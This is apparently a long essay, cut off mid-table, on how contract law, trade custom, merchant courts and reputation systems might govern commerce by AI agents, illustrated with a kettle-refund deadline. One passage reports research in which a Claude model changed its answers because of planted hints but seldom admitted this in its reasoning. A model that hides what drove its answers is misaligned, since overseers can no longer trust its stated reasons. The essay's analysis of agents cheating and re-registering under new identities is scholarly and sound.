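B2C2's programmer chose the price of 10 bitcoin, and lawyers could ask him why, but nobody chose the ten-minute deadline in the refund case. The engineers who trained the model were not thinking about kettle refunds, and the shop's manager may have told its agent only to settle complaints cheaply. A court that looked for the programmer's knowledge would find several people, none of whom knew about the deadline. The majority's test also requires knowledge, so a shop would be safer the less it understood its agents.

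The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, thinks this made the case relatively easy, because lawyers could check the programmer's account against the software. If they ask a current AI agent why it agreed to something, it composes a new answer, which may be different the next day. Companies can already keep good records of what an agent was told and what it did, but there may be no reliable record of why it did so. Hoffman cites Anthropic research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, changed its answers in response to planted hints but acknowledged the hints in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

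One part of the majority's test still works for a habit that nobody designed. A manager may learn that most customers never notice the deadline but leave the agents running because doing so saves money. A court can find evidence of that knowledge in an email, without questioning an agent. Mance's test would go further and also cover a shop that never checked but would have seen the problem if it had.

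Cheong and Zou would rely on laws against unconscionable conduct instead. Australia's consumer law lets a court examine a whole "system of conduct", so a customer could challenge how the shop handles complaints in general. US courts can weigh how unfair a term is together with how unfairly one side obtained it. Both approaches suit the refund case better than the law of mistake, because the main complaint is that thousands of agents reliably did the same harmful thing, rather than that one agent erred.

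### A history between the same two parties

Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which defines usage of trade, also defines a course of dealing as a pattern in earlier transactions between the same two parties that a court can fairly treat as "a common basis of understanding for interpreting their expressions and other conduct". Others in the trade need not follow the same pattern. When they conflict, express terms prevail over a course of dealing, which prevails over a usage of trade.

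This argument fails against the customer who bought one kettle, because she has no history with the shop, but it is much stronger against a café chain that orders kettles every month. Suppose the chain's agent has let forty earlier complaints close after ten minutes with a half refund, and the chain then demands a full refund on the forty-first. The shop can say that the two of them normally settle complaints this way.

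The chain could reply that its managers never read the exchanges, so they shared no understanding with the shop. Attribution makes the forty settlements the chain's acts, but it doesn't establish what anyone at the chain believed. Still, courts usually infer understanding from conduct, and forty half refunds would appear in the chain's accounts. I expect the chain would lose unless it could show that the shop had treated each settlement as a one-off.

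Hoffman worries about the opposite case, in which two agents close a deal overnight with no history. Judges normally interpret an unclear term by looking at past conduct and shared practice, but here there may be neither. He compares this to *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an 1864 English case about cotton due to arrive on a ship named the *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, and nothing showed which one the parties meant. A convention among agents would fill such a gap, which is a reason to expect courts to welcome evidence of one, at least between businesses.

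### Silence and ratification

Silence does not normally count as acceptance. In *Felthouse v. Bindley* (1862), an uncle wrote to his nephew that he would consider the nephew's horse his if he heard no more. The English court held that the uncle could not impose a contract this way. A shop likewise can't bind a stranger by announcing that it will treat ten minutes of silence as acceptance.

American law makes an exception, treating silence as acceptance, where earlier dealings make it reasonable to expect a party to say so if it refuses an offer. This exception covers the café chain if its agent has always objected promptly to offers it did not want, but it does not cover the kettle customer.

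A principal can also ratify an agent's unauthorised act, which means approving it afterwards, and keeping the benefits can count as approval. Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, gives an example in its May 2026 podcast *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* A manufacturer configures its purchasing agent wrongly, and the agent accepts terms that make the manufacturer cover claims against its suppliers, even claims the suppliers caused. The agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend, and on Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. McCormack says that by the time anyone notices, the company has ratified most of the deals, although no human has read the terms.

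That conclusion assumes that the company had notice of the terms in its agent's log. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, a ratification does not bind a principal who did not know the material facts and was unaware of not knowing them. The manufacturer may not qualify for this exception, since it knew that it was letting software accept contracts unread. The customer has a better case, because she could not tell from a refund of half her money that she had given up the rest, and she complained the next day.

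A clear message asking her to confirm or reject the settlement would help the shop. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) makes the similar point that, under UETA's rule on errors, a customer who could have corrected a mistake and chose not to has arguably adopted the transaction.

### Common practice as evidence of care

A customer who has lost only half the price of a kettle would normally sue for breach of contract, because negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses. Negligence matters if someone gets hurt. Suppose the agents close the complaint about the cracked kettle after ten minutes, nobody checks the rest of the batch, and another kettle splits and scalds a child. The shop then argues that every shop's agents close complaints this way.

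Courts accept common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but it does not decide the matter. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the east coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but the tugs had no working receivers and did not take shelter. Coastal tug owners did not generally supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

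Hand later put the test for care into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). It is careless to skip a precaution if the burden *B* of taking it is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*. If a human check on each reported crack costs £3, and one unchecked report in 10,000 leads to a £60,000 injury, then *PL* is £6, so the shop should pay for the check even if no other shop does.

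Common practice can also count against someone who departs from it. If nearly every assistant answers a shop within ten minutes and one takes fifteen, its users could claim that the company behind it failed to provide the service with reasonable care. The company would have a legal reason to build the ten-minute deadline into its product, even though no court had held that customers must meet it.

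### Attaching terms and a forum to a payment

The Legal Context Protocol, launched on 24 June 2026, is a technical standard for recording the legal terms of agents' transactions. The American Arbitration Association runs it with Integra Ledger, a blockchain company. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, a transaction works like this:

1. Before committing, the buyer's agent retrieves the terms for that transaction.
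2. It checks them against a fingerprint that the seller has quoted. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, and changing the text changes the code.
3. If the agent goes ahead, the payment record stores the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms.
4. In a later dispute, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its copy and show that the terms are the original ones.

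The terms can also name the governing law and a forum for disputes. In the podcast, McCormack said that sellers could include a dispute clause but that the protocol would not require one. The protocol only proves what the terms were and does not make an agreement enforceable.

Whether it proves consent is less clear. A pre-launch draft on the Legal Context Protocol website described four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an agent that finds the terms and proceeds has implicitly consented to them. Higher levels add the fingerprint, a digital signature and links to services such as arbitration. A court does not have to accept the draft's view of consent. In *Quoine*, putting a document online was not enough, although an agent that has fetched the terms is in a weaker position to deny consent than a user who never saw them.

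In the refund case, the protocol could help either side. If the shop's published terms included the ten-minute deadline, it would be an express term, and the shop would no longer need to prove that the deadline was an established practice. If the terms promised a full refund but the agents had gradually started paying half, the customer could prove what the shop had promised.

A clause that sends disputes to arbitration could matter more than the record. US courts can set aside an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds, such as corruption, and an ordinary mistake of law is not one of them. So an arbitrator who accepted the deadline could bind the customer to it even if a judge would have rejected it. English law treats an arbitration clause as unfair to a consumer whose claim is £5,000 or less, so a kettle buyer in England could still go to court.

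The founding contributors include Google, IBM, Wayfair, the payments company Circle and several blockchain networks. Their support is better documented than any use of the protocol. The launch announcement doesn't include the number of shops that publish terms this way or the number of disputes decided using the protocol's records.

The association has an interest in the protocol's success because it charges fees for handling disputes, although it is a nonprofit and McCormack says it has no commercial stake in the volume of transactions. A sample file in the Legal Context Protocol draft named the association's commercial arbitration rules, and according to the protocol's website, Integra's own version of the software connects disputes to the association. Sellers can choose another forum, but many people keep whatever a sample file contains.

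### Whether to build first or wait for the cases

In *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*, published in April 2026, McCormack and Hoffman urge the companies building the market for agentic commerce to shape its legal infrastructure early. According to the American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they argue that courts and regulators will otherwise apply doctrines that nobody designed for autonomous agents, with costly, fragmented and unpredictable results. Online shopping became reliable because people clicked, read notices and could later explain what they had agreed to, and agents remove much of that.

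According to Consumer Finance Monitor, Hoffman himself observes that courts have historically adapted old doctrines to new technologies one case at a time, though it is an open question whether that will be enough. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* points out that a court can decide whether a deal binds someone without deciding whether a machine has intentions. The association says in its launch statement that contract law has long accommodated automated contracting.

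The reply is fairly convincing for large disputes between businesses. B2C2 and Quoine could afford to litigate, and later courts could apply, criticise and revise the test in the judgment. Better records would make such cases cheaper whichever doctrine the court used, so the two positions are compatible for these disputes.

Small consumer disputes are different, because courts can adapt a doctrine only when someone brings them a case, and hardly anyone will sue over so little money. Consumer Finance Monitor mentions possible class actions over errors that agents repeat across thousands or millions of transactions, and a class action could put the ten-minute deadline before a judge. But US law generally lets companies use arbitration clauses to rule out class actions. Each customer would then have to bring her own claim before an arbitrator, whose decision would usually be private and would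 not bind later arbitrators.

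## How merchants made and enforced their own rules

Many traders use arbitrators even when they could easily afford to go to court, and some trades have run their own tribunals for more than a century. Scholars call this private ordering, meaning that the parties or their associations, rather than the state, make and enforce the rules. Private ordering is an obvious model for AI agents, whose principals may live under different laws and rarely have enough at stake to sue. Its supporters' favourite example is the law merchant, or *lex mercatoria*, a body of commercial law that medieval traders supposedly made for themselves.

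### The familiar story

In the usual telling, a cloth merchant from Bruges meets a spice dealer from Florence at one of the great fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France. Neither knows the other's law, no state can enforce their bargain, and both will soon leave for another town. They rely on customs that long-distance traders share throughout Europe. If they have a dispute, judges elected by the merchants settle it quickly, and nobody will deal with a trader who ignores the judgment.

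Benson (2010) describes the law merchant as "privately produced, privately adjudicated and privately enforced", and dates its dominance in Europe and the Middle East to the end of the eleventh century. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, built a well-known economic model on a similar picture. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, points out that the story combines three claims: that the merchants' law was the same everywhere, independent of other authorities, and made up of custom.

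Lawyers in international arbitration have cited this story to support a commercial law that does not depend on any state. Around 2000, some commentators wanted a similar law for the internet. Stephen Sachs came across the idea then, as an intern for a committee of the US Congress, while writing a memo on whose law applies when a New Yorker defrauds a Californian through a website hosted in Delaware. He later tested the story against the records of an English fair.

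### An abbot's court at St Ives

St Ives, a village in Huntingdonshire, held one of the largest fairs in thirteenth-century England. Fourteen of its court's annual rolls survive from between 1270 and 1324, the best record left by any English fair of the time. Sachs (2002), in *The 'Law Merchant' and the Fair Court of St. Ives*, found that the court belonged to the abbot of Ramsey. Henry I had granted the abbey the right to hold the fair in 1110. The abbot or his representatives appointed the steward, bailiffs and clerks. His men seized the goods of defendants who did not appear and took others to jail, and the fines went into his treasury.

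People at the fair knew that the abbot and his bailiffs were in charge. In 1287 the court summoned Totte Simon for collecting a tax on wool without the bailiffs' permission. In 1293 a plaintiff complained that a private person's servant had tried to seize his goods, which only the abbot and his bailiffs could do. Merchants helped decide cases, but unfree tenants did the same in ordinary manor courts.

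Another case from 1293 suggests the court's rules were predictable. William Martin owed £11 to a London cloth merchant. Two days into the case he produced a deed in which the merchant supposedly confirmed that Martin had paid. The merchant's representative called it a forgery and asked for a jury. Martin replied that nobody could challenge another man's deed, and the court agreed and fined the representative for a false claim. Sachs thinks the deed was certainly forged and that Martin took the risk because he knew this rule would protect him. But where the rolls mention the "law merchant", Sachs finds a mixture of local custom and ideas of fair dealing, and no sign that anyone at St Ives thought of it as a law for all Europe.

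### Charters, shipwrecks and the fairs of Champagne

In *The Medieval Law Merchant*, the legal historian Emily Kadens makes a broader case, starting with the texts that use the phrase "law merchant". The *Little Red Book of Bristol*, from the late thirteenth century, describes the procedure of fair, market and port courts but does not discuss the rules of sale. In the *Carta Mercatoria* of 1303, Edward I told his officers to do speedy justice "according to the Law Merchant", but the same charter required contract disputes to be decided by the customs of the fair or town where the parties made their contract. An English chancellor, in 1473, was one of the first people known to have called the law merchant a universal law. The idea caught on only in the seventeenth century, when writers such as Gerard Malynes used it to argue that commercial cases belonged outside the common law courts.

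Customs that looked alike could also differ in how much they required a merchant to pay, so one who knew the general custom might still not know what he owed. If a ship sank and the crew saved part of the cargo, most maritime codes made the cargo's owner pay freight only on that part. But Lübeck had one rule that required half the usual freight and another that required all of it. The statutes of the Hanseatic League, an association of northern trading towns, required half if the ship sank in the first half of the voyage and a share in proportion to the distance if it sank later.

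International traders were also a small minority at the fairs. A document from 1277, supposedly signed by "all" the merchants of Ypres who attended the Champagne fairs, has only eleven names, although Ypres was one of the main Flemish towns that sent traders there. International traders sold to monasteries, knights, artisans and peasants as well as to one another. Kadens asks why local customers would have given up their own law for one that foreigners had made for themselves. A shopper could ask much the same about a refund deadline that began as a convention among AI agents.

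In Champagne, too, the courts were public. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) describes four levels of courts under the counts of Champagne. By the 1170s the counts had also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1220s were holding a court throughout each fair and by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Town and church courts competed with them for cases, which gave each court a reason to judge foreigners fairly.

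The same authorities could ruin the trade they protected. In January 1297, after France had annexed Champagne, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. Tax revenue from the other five fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–99.

### Replies to the historians

Some defenders reject the criticism. *One More Time With Feeling* argues that the evidence contradicts the charge that the law merchant is a myth, and defends the picture of international trade as formally ungoverned. Others set the history aside but still see a problem of enforcement. A 2025 review of the economic model, Truth on the Market's *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, accepts some doubt about whether the law merchant existed as a legal code. Even so, a merchant who sells bad goods and leaves town is still out of reach, whatever the law.

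Kadens herself provides some of the evidence for private courts. The merchant guilds of Flemish towns told their members to avoid English fair courts and take disputes with one another to a judge elected by the guild. Merchants could clearly run courts, but each guild had its own, so this evidence supports private ordering but not a common European law.

Dyble identifies a milder version of the thesis, in which merchants' law was largely customary and essentially the same everywhere. This version treats the gradual influence of commercial habits on the law as proof that a complete body of merchant law existed at a particular time. Dyble also thinks critics have blamed the wrong person. Sachs directs his criticism at Levin Goldschmidt, a nineteenth-century German historian of commercial law, but Goldschmidt never used the phrase *lex mercatoria* in his history and gave town statutes and Roman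 law much of the credit.

The historians have the stronger case on whether merchants had a universal and independent law. Their evidence is less conclusive about how often merchants settled disputes among themselves, because informal settlements, unlike cases in public courts, left no records.

### A judge with a record book

Even if the history is wrong, the model that Milgrom and colleagues built explains how a judge who can't seize anything could still keep traders honest. In each deal, two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, both earn 0, as if they hadn't traded. No two traders meet twice, and without help nobody knows what a partner did before, so everyone cheats.

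If everyone knew everyone's history, traders could refuse to deal with cheats. Spreading that much information would be expensive, so the model gives the job to a judge who keeps a list of unpaid judgments. Each deal then goes through these steps:

1. Each trader can pay a fee, *Q*, to ask whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim can appeal, at a cost of *C*, but only if he asked in step 1.
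4. If the complaint is true, the judge awards the victim an amount *J*.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay. Paying costs him *f*(*J*), which may be more than *J* if it is expensive to transfer wealth.
6. The judge records a judgment that remains unpaid, and nobody who checks will trade honestly with that person again.

The system works if everyone gains by doing their part. The award must cost the cheat at least as much as he gained by cheating, and it must cover the victim's cost of appealing. But it can't be so large that the cheat would rather leave the trade than pay. If a trader values the next deal at δ times this one, all of this holds when

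(1 − *Q*)δ / (1 − δ) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and *f*(*C*)

The left-hand side is the value of all the trader's future honest deals, after paying for the checks. In one example, an honest deal earns 1, cheating earns 7, a check costs 1/3, an appeal costs 3, and half the value of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim. An award of 3 then just covers the victim's appeal and costs the cheat 6, which cancels his extra gain. If δ is 0.9, his future deals are worth 2/3 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 6, so he has just enough reason to pay.

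Software could make checks and appeals almost free. If *Q* and *C* fell to zero in this example, the smallest workable δ would drop from 0.9 to about 0.86. The drop is small because most of the pressure to be honest comes from the value of future trade. Some appeals would also remain expensive, because someone still has to inspect the cracked kettle.

A trader who checks a stranger helps everyone, because cheats then find fewer partners, but he would rather leave the expense to others. The judge gives each trader a selfish reason to check by hearing later complaints only from those who did.

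Milgrom and colleagues allow that a local lord could have appointed the judges, so the public courts of Champagne don't refute their argument. In 1283–85 the wardens of the fairs even threatened to exclude everyone from Artois after a toll-keeper there imprisoned a merchant on his way to the fairs. But the wardens could also imprison people, so the fairs don't show that a record book alone would have been enough.

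### Diamond, cotton and grain dealers

Better evidence comes from modern trades, which Lisa Bernstein, an American law professor, has studied since the early 1990s. Her first study, published in 1992, was of New York's Diamond Dealers Club, whose members had to agree to bring their disputes to the club's arbitrators, who were also dealers. The club kept a case secret as long as the loser paid. If he did not pay in time, it posted his photograph in the clubroom and informed diamond exchanges around the world. This closely resembles the model, in which paying keeps a trader's record clean.

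Her 2001 study of the American cotton trade described a larger system. Most sales between merchants, or between merchants and textile mills, came under rules the trade had written, and merchants' tribunals heard the disputes. A firm that defied a ruling could lose its membership, and with it the trust of the people it needed to trade with. The traders also knew one another socially, so news of bad behaviour travelled quickly.

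Grain dealers have done something similar for even longer. The National Grain and Feed Association began arbitrating disputes in 1896 and has published written decisions since 1902. Bernstein explains in *Merchant law in a merchant court* that members must submit all disputes with other members to the association. If a member refuses to arbitrate or ignores an award, the association can report this in its newsletter and suspend or expel the member. The association's four sets of trade rules cover matters from contract formation to damages. A case should take less than six months.

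All of these systems depend on the state. American courts enforce arbitration awards, so a winner can go to a judge if the threat of exclusion fails. Kadens (2004), in *Order within Law, Variety within Custom*, similarly argues that medieval merchants' customs might not have worked without public power behind them.

### Customs that traders could not agree on

Bernstein found that the grain arbitrators rely on custom less than a judge would, even though they know the trade thoroughly. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, American courts must read a contract in light of trade usage, but the association's arbitrators do not let usage change a written term or a trade rule.

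She explains this by distinguishing the norms traders follow while they want to keep dealing from the rules they want an arbitrator to apply once the relationship is over. A grain buyer might accept a late delivery from a supplier he likes. If an arbitrator later treated that favour as a right, buyers would stop doing favours. Similarly, a shop whose agents often reopen refund complaints for regular customers would have a reason to stop if a court might hold that every customer was entitled to the same treatment.

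Some supposed customs did not exist. In a 1999 study, Bernstein examined attempts by trade associations, including those for hay, grain, textiles and silk, to write down their customs in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Members often disagreed about common terms and practices. In those cases, an association that published a rule was choosing one practice over others, even if it called the result the custom of the trade.

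Courts have not been good at finding out what a trade's customs are. In *Custom in the Courts*, Bernstein (2015) examined reported American cases from 1970 to 2007 in which someone relied on a trade usage in a dispute over a sale. In most, the only evidence came from the parties or their employees, who had an interest in the answer. Expert witnesses testified in at most 31.5% of the cases, and nobody in any of them produced figures on how often traders followed the practice. Reported cases may not be typical of all disputes, but such evidence is a weak basis for a rule that can bind a whole trade.

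Agents' logs could easily supply the missing figures. A court could learn that assistants accepted half refunds in, say, 94% of complaints about kettles, but it still wouldn't know whether the shops had offered the money as a favour or the assistants had treated it as all they could claim. Bernstein would prefer courts to stick to what businesses wrote in their contracts. That would protect a customer whose shop had promised a full refund, but not one whose terms of sale included the ten-minute deadline.

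### Whalers and the people outside the group

The case for trusting traders' own rules draws heavily on the work of Robert Ellickson, who also studied the ranchers of Shasta County. He argued that members of a close-knit group tend to develop norms that make them as well off as possible in their everyday dealings with one another. He called a group close-knit if its members could all reward and punish each other and news about them circulated. In 1989 he tested the idea on whalers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, who often had to decide which of two ships owned a whale.

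| Whale | What made it difficult | Who owned it |
|---|---|---|
| Right whale | Slow, and seldom broke free | The ship whose line held it |
| Sperm whale | Fast and dangerous, and often broke the line | The crew that first harpooned it, as long as they kept up the chase |
| Finback whale | Sank when killed and washed ashore days later | The killer, who paid a reward to the finder |

The rules fit the animals well. If a sperm whale had belonged only to a ship with a line on it, a crew could have weakened it at great risk and then lost it to a fresher boat. But explaining a known rule is easier than predicting it, so the fit is only suggestive. The state also helped whalers enforce the finback rule. In 1880 a man in Massachusetts found a dead finback on a beach and sold it at auction. In *Ghen v. Rich* (1881), a federal court applied the whalers' custom and made the buyer pay the crew that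 had killed it.

These rules all divided whales among whalers, but none limited how many they killed. Whalers went on to destroy many of the whale populations they depended on. Ellickson's claim covers only members' dealings with one another, so the rules may harm outsiders, as the landowners' waste harms their neighbours in Zdybel's example.

In the refund case, the members would be the shops, the platforms and the companies that make shopping assistants. They deal with each other constantly, can retaliate against each other, and all save money if complaints close quickly. The customer has one broken kettle and can't reward or punish any of them. Even if an assistant works for her, the company that makes it will deal with the same shop again in a few minutes.

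### When a cheat can come back under a new name

All of these systems depend on traders being unable to change their names easily. A diamond dealer whose photograph was on the wall could not return the next morning as somebody else, but the owner of an AI agent may be able to.

Suppose an agent earns 10 in each period from honest trade, and could instead earn 60 once by cheating. Profit earned one period from now is worth 0.9 times the same profit today, so all future honest profit is worth 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90 today.

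| What the agent does | This period | Later profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays honest | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Cheats and loses access for good | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Cheats, then pays 5 for a new identity with full access | 55 | 90 | 145 |

The threat of exclusion keeps the agent honest, but it stops working if a new identity costs 5. Coming back would have to cost at least 50 to deter cheating.

A market could raise the cost of returning under a new identity by making newcomers wait. If a new identity earned nothing for its first seven periods, a returning cheat would lose about 47 in profit on top of the fee of 5. Seven periods is the shortest wait that would deter cheating, but it would also cost honest newcomers about half of everything they could expect to earn. A market where identities are cheap therefore favours established firms.

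Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, analyse this problem for AI agents in general terms. In their model, the value of cheating now is

(θ − κ_S)*v* − κ_R + β*V*′

Here *v* is the amount of business the agent handles, and θ is the share of it the agent could steal. κ_S is the share it must leave as a deposit, which it would forfeit if it stole. κ_R is the direct cost of starting again, β is the weight on the next period, and *V*′ is the value of the position from which the agent restarts. In the example, θ*v* is 60, there is no deposit, κ_R is 5 and β*V*′ is 90.

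A deposit works without anyone knowing who is behind the agent. In the example, a deposit of 45 would be enough, since 145 − 45 = 100. But honest agents have to tie up the money too, and Gatta and colleagues point out that this makes honest work less profitable. They also find that making a cheat start again with an empty record generally deters better than only lowering its score, because a cheat with a lowered score keeps a long history that still attracts customers.

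Their least expected result is that a better reputation can make cheating more tempting. Customers trust a well-reviewed agent with more money, which increases both its future fees and the amount it could steal. Suppose an agent handles $1,000 a week, keeps 2% as a fee and could steal half. With the same discount of 0.9, its present and future fees are worth $200 and the theft is worth $500. If good reviews raise its business to $10,000 a week, these figures become $2,000 and $5,000, so the net gain from stealing rises from $300 to $3,000. With a 10% fee, the fees would be worth more than the theft at either volume, and a better reputation would make the agent more reliable.

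New identities are easiest to get on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a lasting identifier and lets customers attach feedback to it. Gatta and colleagues note that the identifier belongs to the agent and does not reveal who is responsible for that agent. The owner can abandon the identifier and register another.

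### How much of this carries over to agents

The merchants' systems relied on repeated dealing, known identities, exclusion that hurt a trader's business, and courts to fall back on. AI agents that act for businesses could meet all of these conditions. A wholesaler's purchasing agent may deal with the same suppliers every day, the wholesaler is a registered company, and a supplier can sue it. An association of such firms could run a tribunal for their agents, much as grain dealers do.

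Shopping assistants fit this pattern less well. The company that makes an assistant deals with a large shop thousands of times a day, so each has a reputation with the other, but the customer may never return. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol can prove which company's agent is asking, while Poppy gives each shop a different identifier for the same customer. That protects her privacy, but it also stops shops from pooling records of people who make false complaints. Shops might then treat every unknown customer as a possible cheat, as markets treat newcomers when people can easily take on new identities.

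Reputation also works poorly against small losses. In *Cheating Pays* (2019), Kadens argues that it may deter big cheats but often fails to deter small ones, because victims do not notice or do not bother to complain. A customer whose assistant accepted half the price of a kettle on her behalf may never learn that she could have had the rest.

Some designers of blockchain systems hope to do without judges. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that automatically moves money when its conditions are met. It is meant to settle in advance what a merchant court would have settled afterwards. This works when everything that matters happens on the ledger, such as a swap of one digital token for another. But a program can't detect whether a kettle is cracked, so someone has to supply that information. ERC-8183, another proposed standard for Ethereum, holds the customer's payment until an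 evaluator, acting as a judge, accepts or rejects the work.

People have also stepped in when the code produced a result they could not accept. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum, to drain about a third of its money. The program had no remedy, so after a vote among holders of the currency, most of the network switched to a version of the ledger that returned the funds, while a minority kept the old one. Ethereum's users could only choose which ledger to use, whereas medieval guilds could back their decisions with force and the grain dealers can turn to a court.

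For shopping agents, the most likely judge is a large platform. It already keeps records of shops, hears complaints and can remove sellers, and it can demand documents that make it harder for them to return under a new identity. Milgrom and colleagues considered a judge who threatens to damage honest traders' reputations unless they pay. They found that the system can survive some threats of this kind, because a judge known for extortion loses business. That protection depends on traders being able to go elsewhere. A shop has the most to fear from exclusion when nearly all of its customers buy on one marketplace, but then it can't leave if the marketplace judges it unfairly.

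## Governance responses and their costs

A shop that can't leave its only marketplace and a customer who misses a ten-minute deadline are in a similar position, because each has to live with a rule that no lawmaker enacted. Anyone who wants to judge such a rule can ask five things about it:

1. Can the people it binds learn of it?
2. Can they avoid it without giving up what they came for?
3. Can they object to someone who has to reply?
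4. Can anyone change it?
5. Does a person or organisation answer for the harm it does?

### Fuller's king and Kolt's agents

Much of this list comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller tells of a king named Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. Rex begins by deciding each case as it comes, which produces no rules. Then he writes a code and keeps it secret. His later rules apply to past conduct, make no sense, contradict each other, command the impossible or change every few weeks. When he has a good code, he ignores it in his own judgments. Fuller concluded that laws should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and that officials should apply them as announced.

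The ten-minute deadline fails several of these requirements. Nobody published it, a software update may change it, and a customer who is asleep when the agents log the fault can't comply. The requirement about officials is hard even to apply, since no official announced anything.

Fuller focused mainly on people who make rules and offered less to those who want to oppose one, but he saw law as a joint effort. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) opens with a passage in which he describes "the cooperative nature of the task of maintaining legality". The questions about objecting to a rule and changing it follow from that idea more than from his eight requirements.

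Hart objected that a poisoner also has principles of good craftsmanship, and that following them doesn't make poisoning right. A shop could likewise publish its deadline, apply it to everyone and never change it, and customers would still lose half their money. The five questions therefore measure how much control people have over a rule. Judging whether the rule is fair requires a separate test, such as the English judges' requirement that a custom be reasonable.

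In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) applies Fuller's requirements to rules made by AI agents far more capable than people. He expects agents to be subject to law, to use contracts and courts, and to make and enforce law. AI already plays a modest part in making law. A city government in Brazil used it to draft legislation in 2023, and some US federal judges have used it to research and draft opinions. Kolt also cites the constitution that Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models, which lists several Claude models among its authors.

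Kolt sees four ways rules made by AI agents could fail. Agents might change rules faster than people can learn them, justify them with reasoning people can't follow, or demand a standard of care people can't meet. They might also adapt a rule in real time, so that it is neither general nor public. Kolt thinks that rules adapted this way "would cease to be law at all" and would amount to arbitrary power. If agents enforced every rule perfectly, they could also punish people before they had a chance to challenge the rule in court.

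Kolt's larger worry is legal disempowerment, in which the legal system becomes so complex and alien that people can no longer take part in it. One remedy is to design agents that obey the law, but he points out that this becomes circular once agents help write the law they obey. He also concedes that the problem is partly old, since corporations have long had more power than any individual and have helped shape the laws that govern them.

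In most of Kolt's examples, a person asked an AI system for a legal text and could have rejected it, but in the refund case nobody asked for a rule, so nobody had a chance to reject one. People can therefore lose a little control even if no AI is superintelligent and no official gives power to a machine.

### Leaving conventions alone

The current policy towards most habits of AI agents is to do nothing, and for most of those habits this works well. If agents always mention the price before the delivery date, no customer is worse off. Some conventions are also easy to dislodge, as in the naming games, and rival shops can advertise something better. Courts can deal with harmful habits when somebody sues.

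In *Agentic Commerce is Coming*, published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Clemens warns that rules written for human buyers will slow useful commerce. He thinks existing law on fraud, consent and liability should largely carry over to agents. The problem is rules that assume a person approved each purchase, such as procurement rules in healthcare, food and finance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires executives of public companies to certify their internal controls, and it is unclear whether an agent's settings count as a control.

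However, Clemens does see a role for regulators. Regulation E, the US rule on disputed electronic payments, has no clear procedure for cases where an agent orders the wrong item. He wants the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to confirm that customers who use agents don't waive all their rights to have errors corrected. Otherwise, he argues, businesses will build costly workarounds that become the industry standard. That would be a convention hardening into a de facto rule, and in this case regulators could prevent it by acting early.

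The objection is strongest for businesses that buy in bulk. At twenty seconds each, a person would need about 67 hours to approve the 12,000 weekend transactions in McCormack's example. A customer with one cracked kettle can spare twenty seconds, so a rule that requires her approval for a refund would hardly slow commerce. Even a clearer Regulation E probably wouldn't help her, though, because her complaint is about the kettle, and she authorised the purchase and the shop took the right amount.

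The government spends nothing if it leaves the deadline alone, but the customer discovers the rule by losing £20 on a £40 kettle, and then has to find a shop that handles complaints differently.

### Registering agents to someone who answers for them

Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that states had to build legal identity. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames to make people easier to tax, and companies today must register before they can sue or be sued. AI agents have no equivalent. One option Hadfield and Koh discuss is requiring every agent that makes contracts to have a registered principal, who would be legally accountable for everything the agent does.

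Holding people liable for everything their AI agents do is difficult because courts seldom hold people liable for events they could not have foreseen or prevented. Even strict liability for defective products has exceptions. The scope of an agent's authority is also vague when its instructions are as general as Hadfield and Koh's example, "go make $1 million". They expect legislators will need to write new liability rules, which would change how companies build agents.

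Another approach is to make the agent a legal person, as the law did with companies. An agent could then be a defendant, but a judgment against it would be worthless unless it had assets that a court could seize. If it held £1,000 and caused £50,000 of damage, its victims would bear the other £49,000. Chaffer and colleagues compare this approach to maritime law, which can hold a ship liable when its owner is distant or unknown. They want each agent to have an identity that its owner can't transfer, so that the agent can't shed its debts and bad record while keeping its money and skills.

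Copying makes any register harder to design. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, describes a simulation in which 16 software planners and 16 exact copies of them served eight customers. He ran it under three sets of rules:

| What a copy counts as | Participants at the end | Who owes the work |
|---|---|---|
| A new, independent supplier | 40 | The copy that takes the task |
| Extra capacity licensed by the original's owner | 24, plus 64 temporary executors without accounts | The temporary executor |
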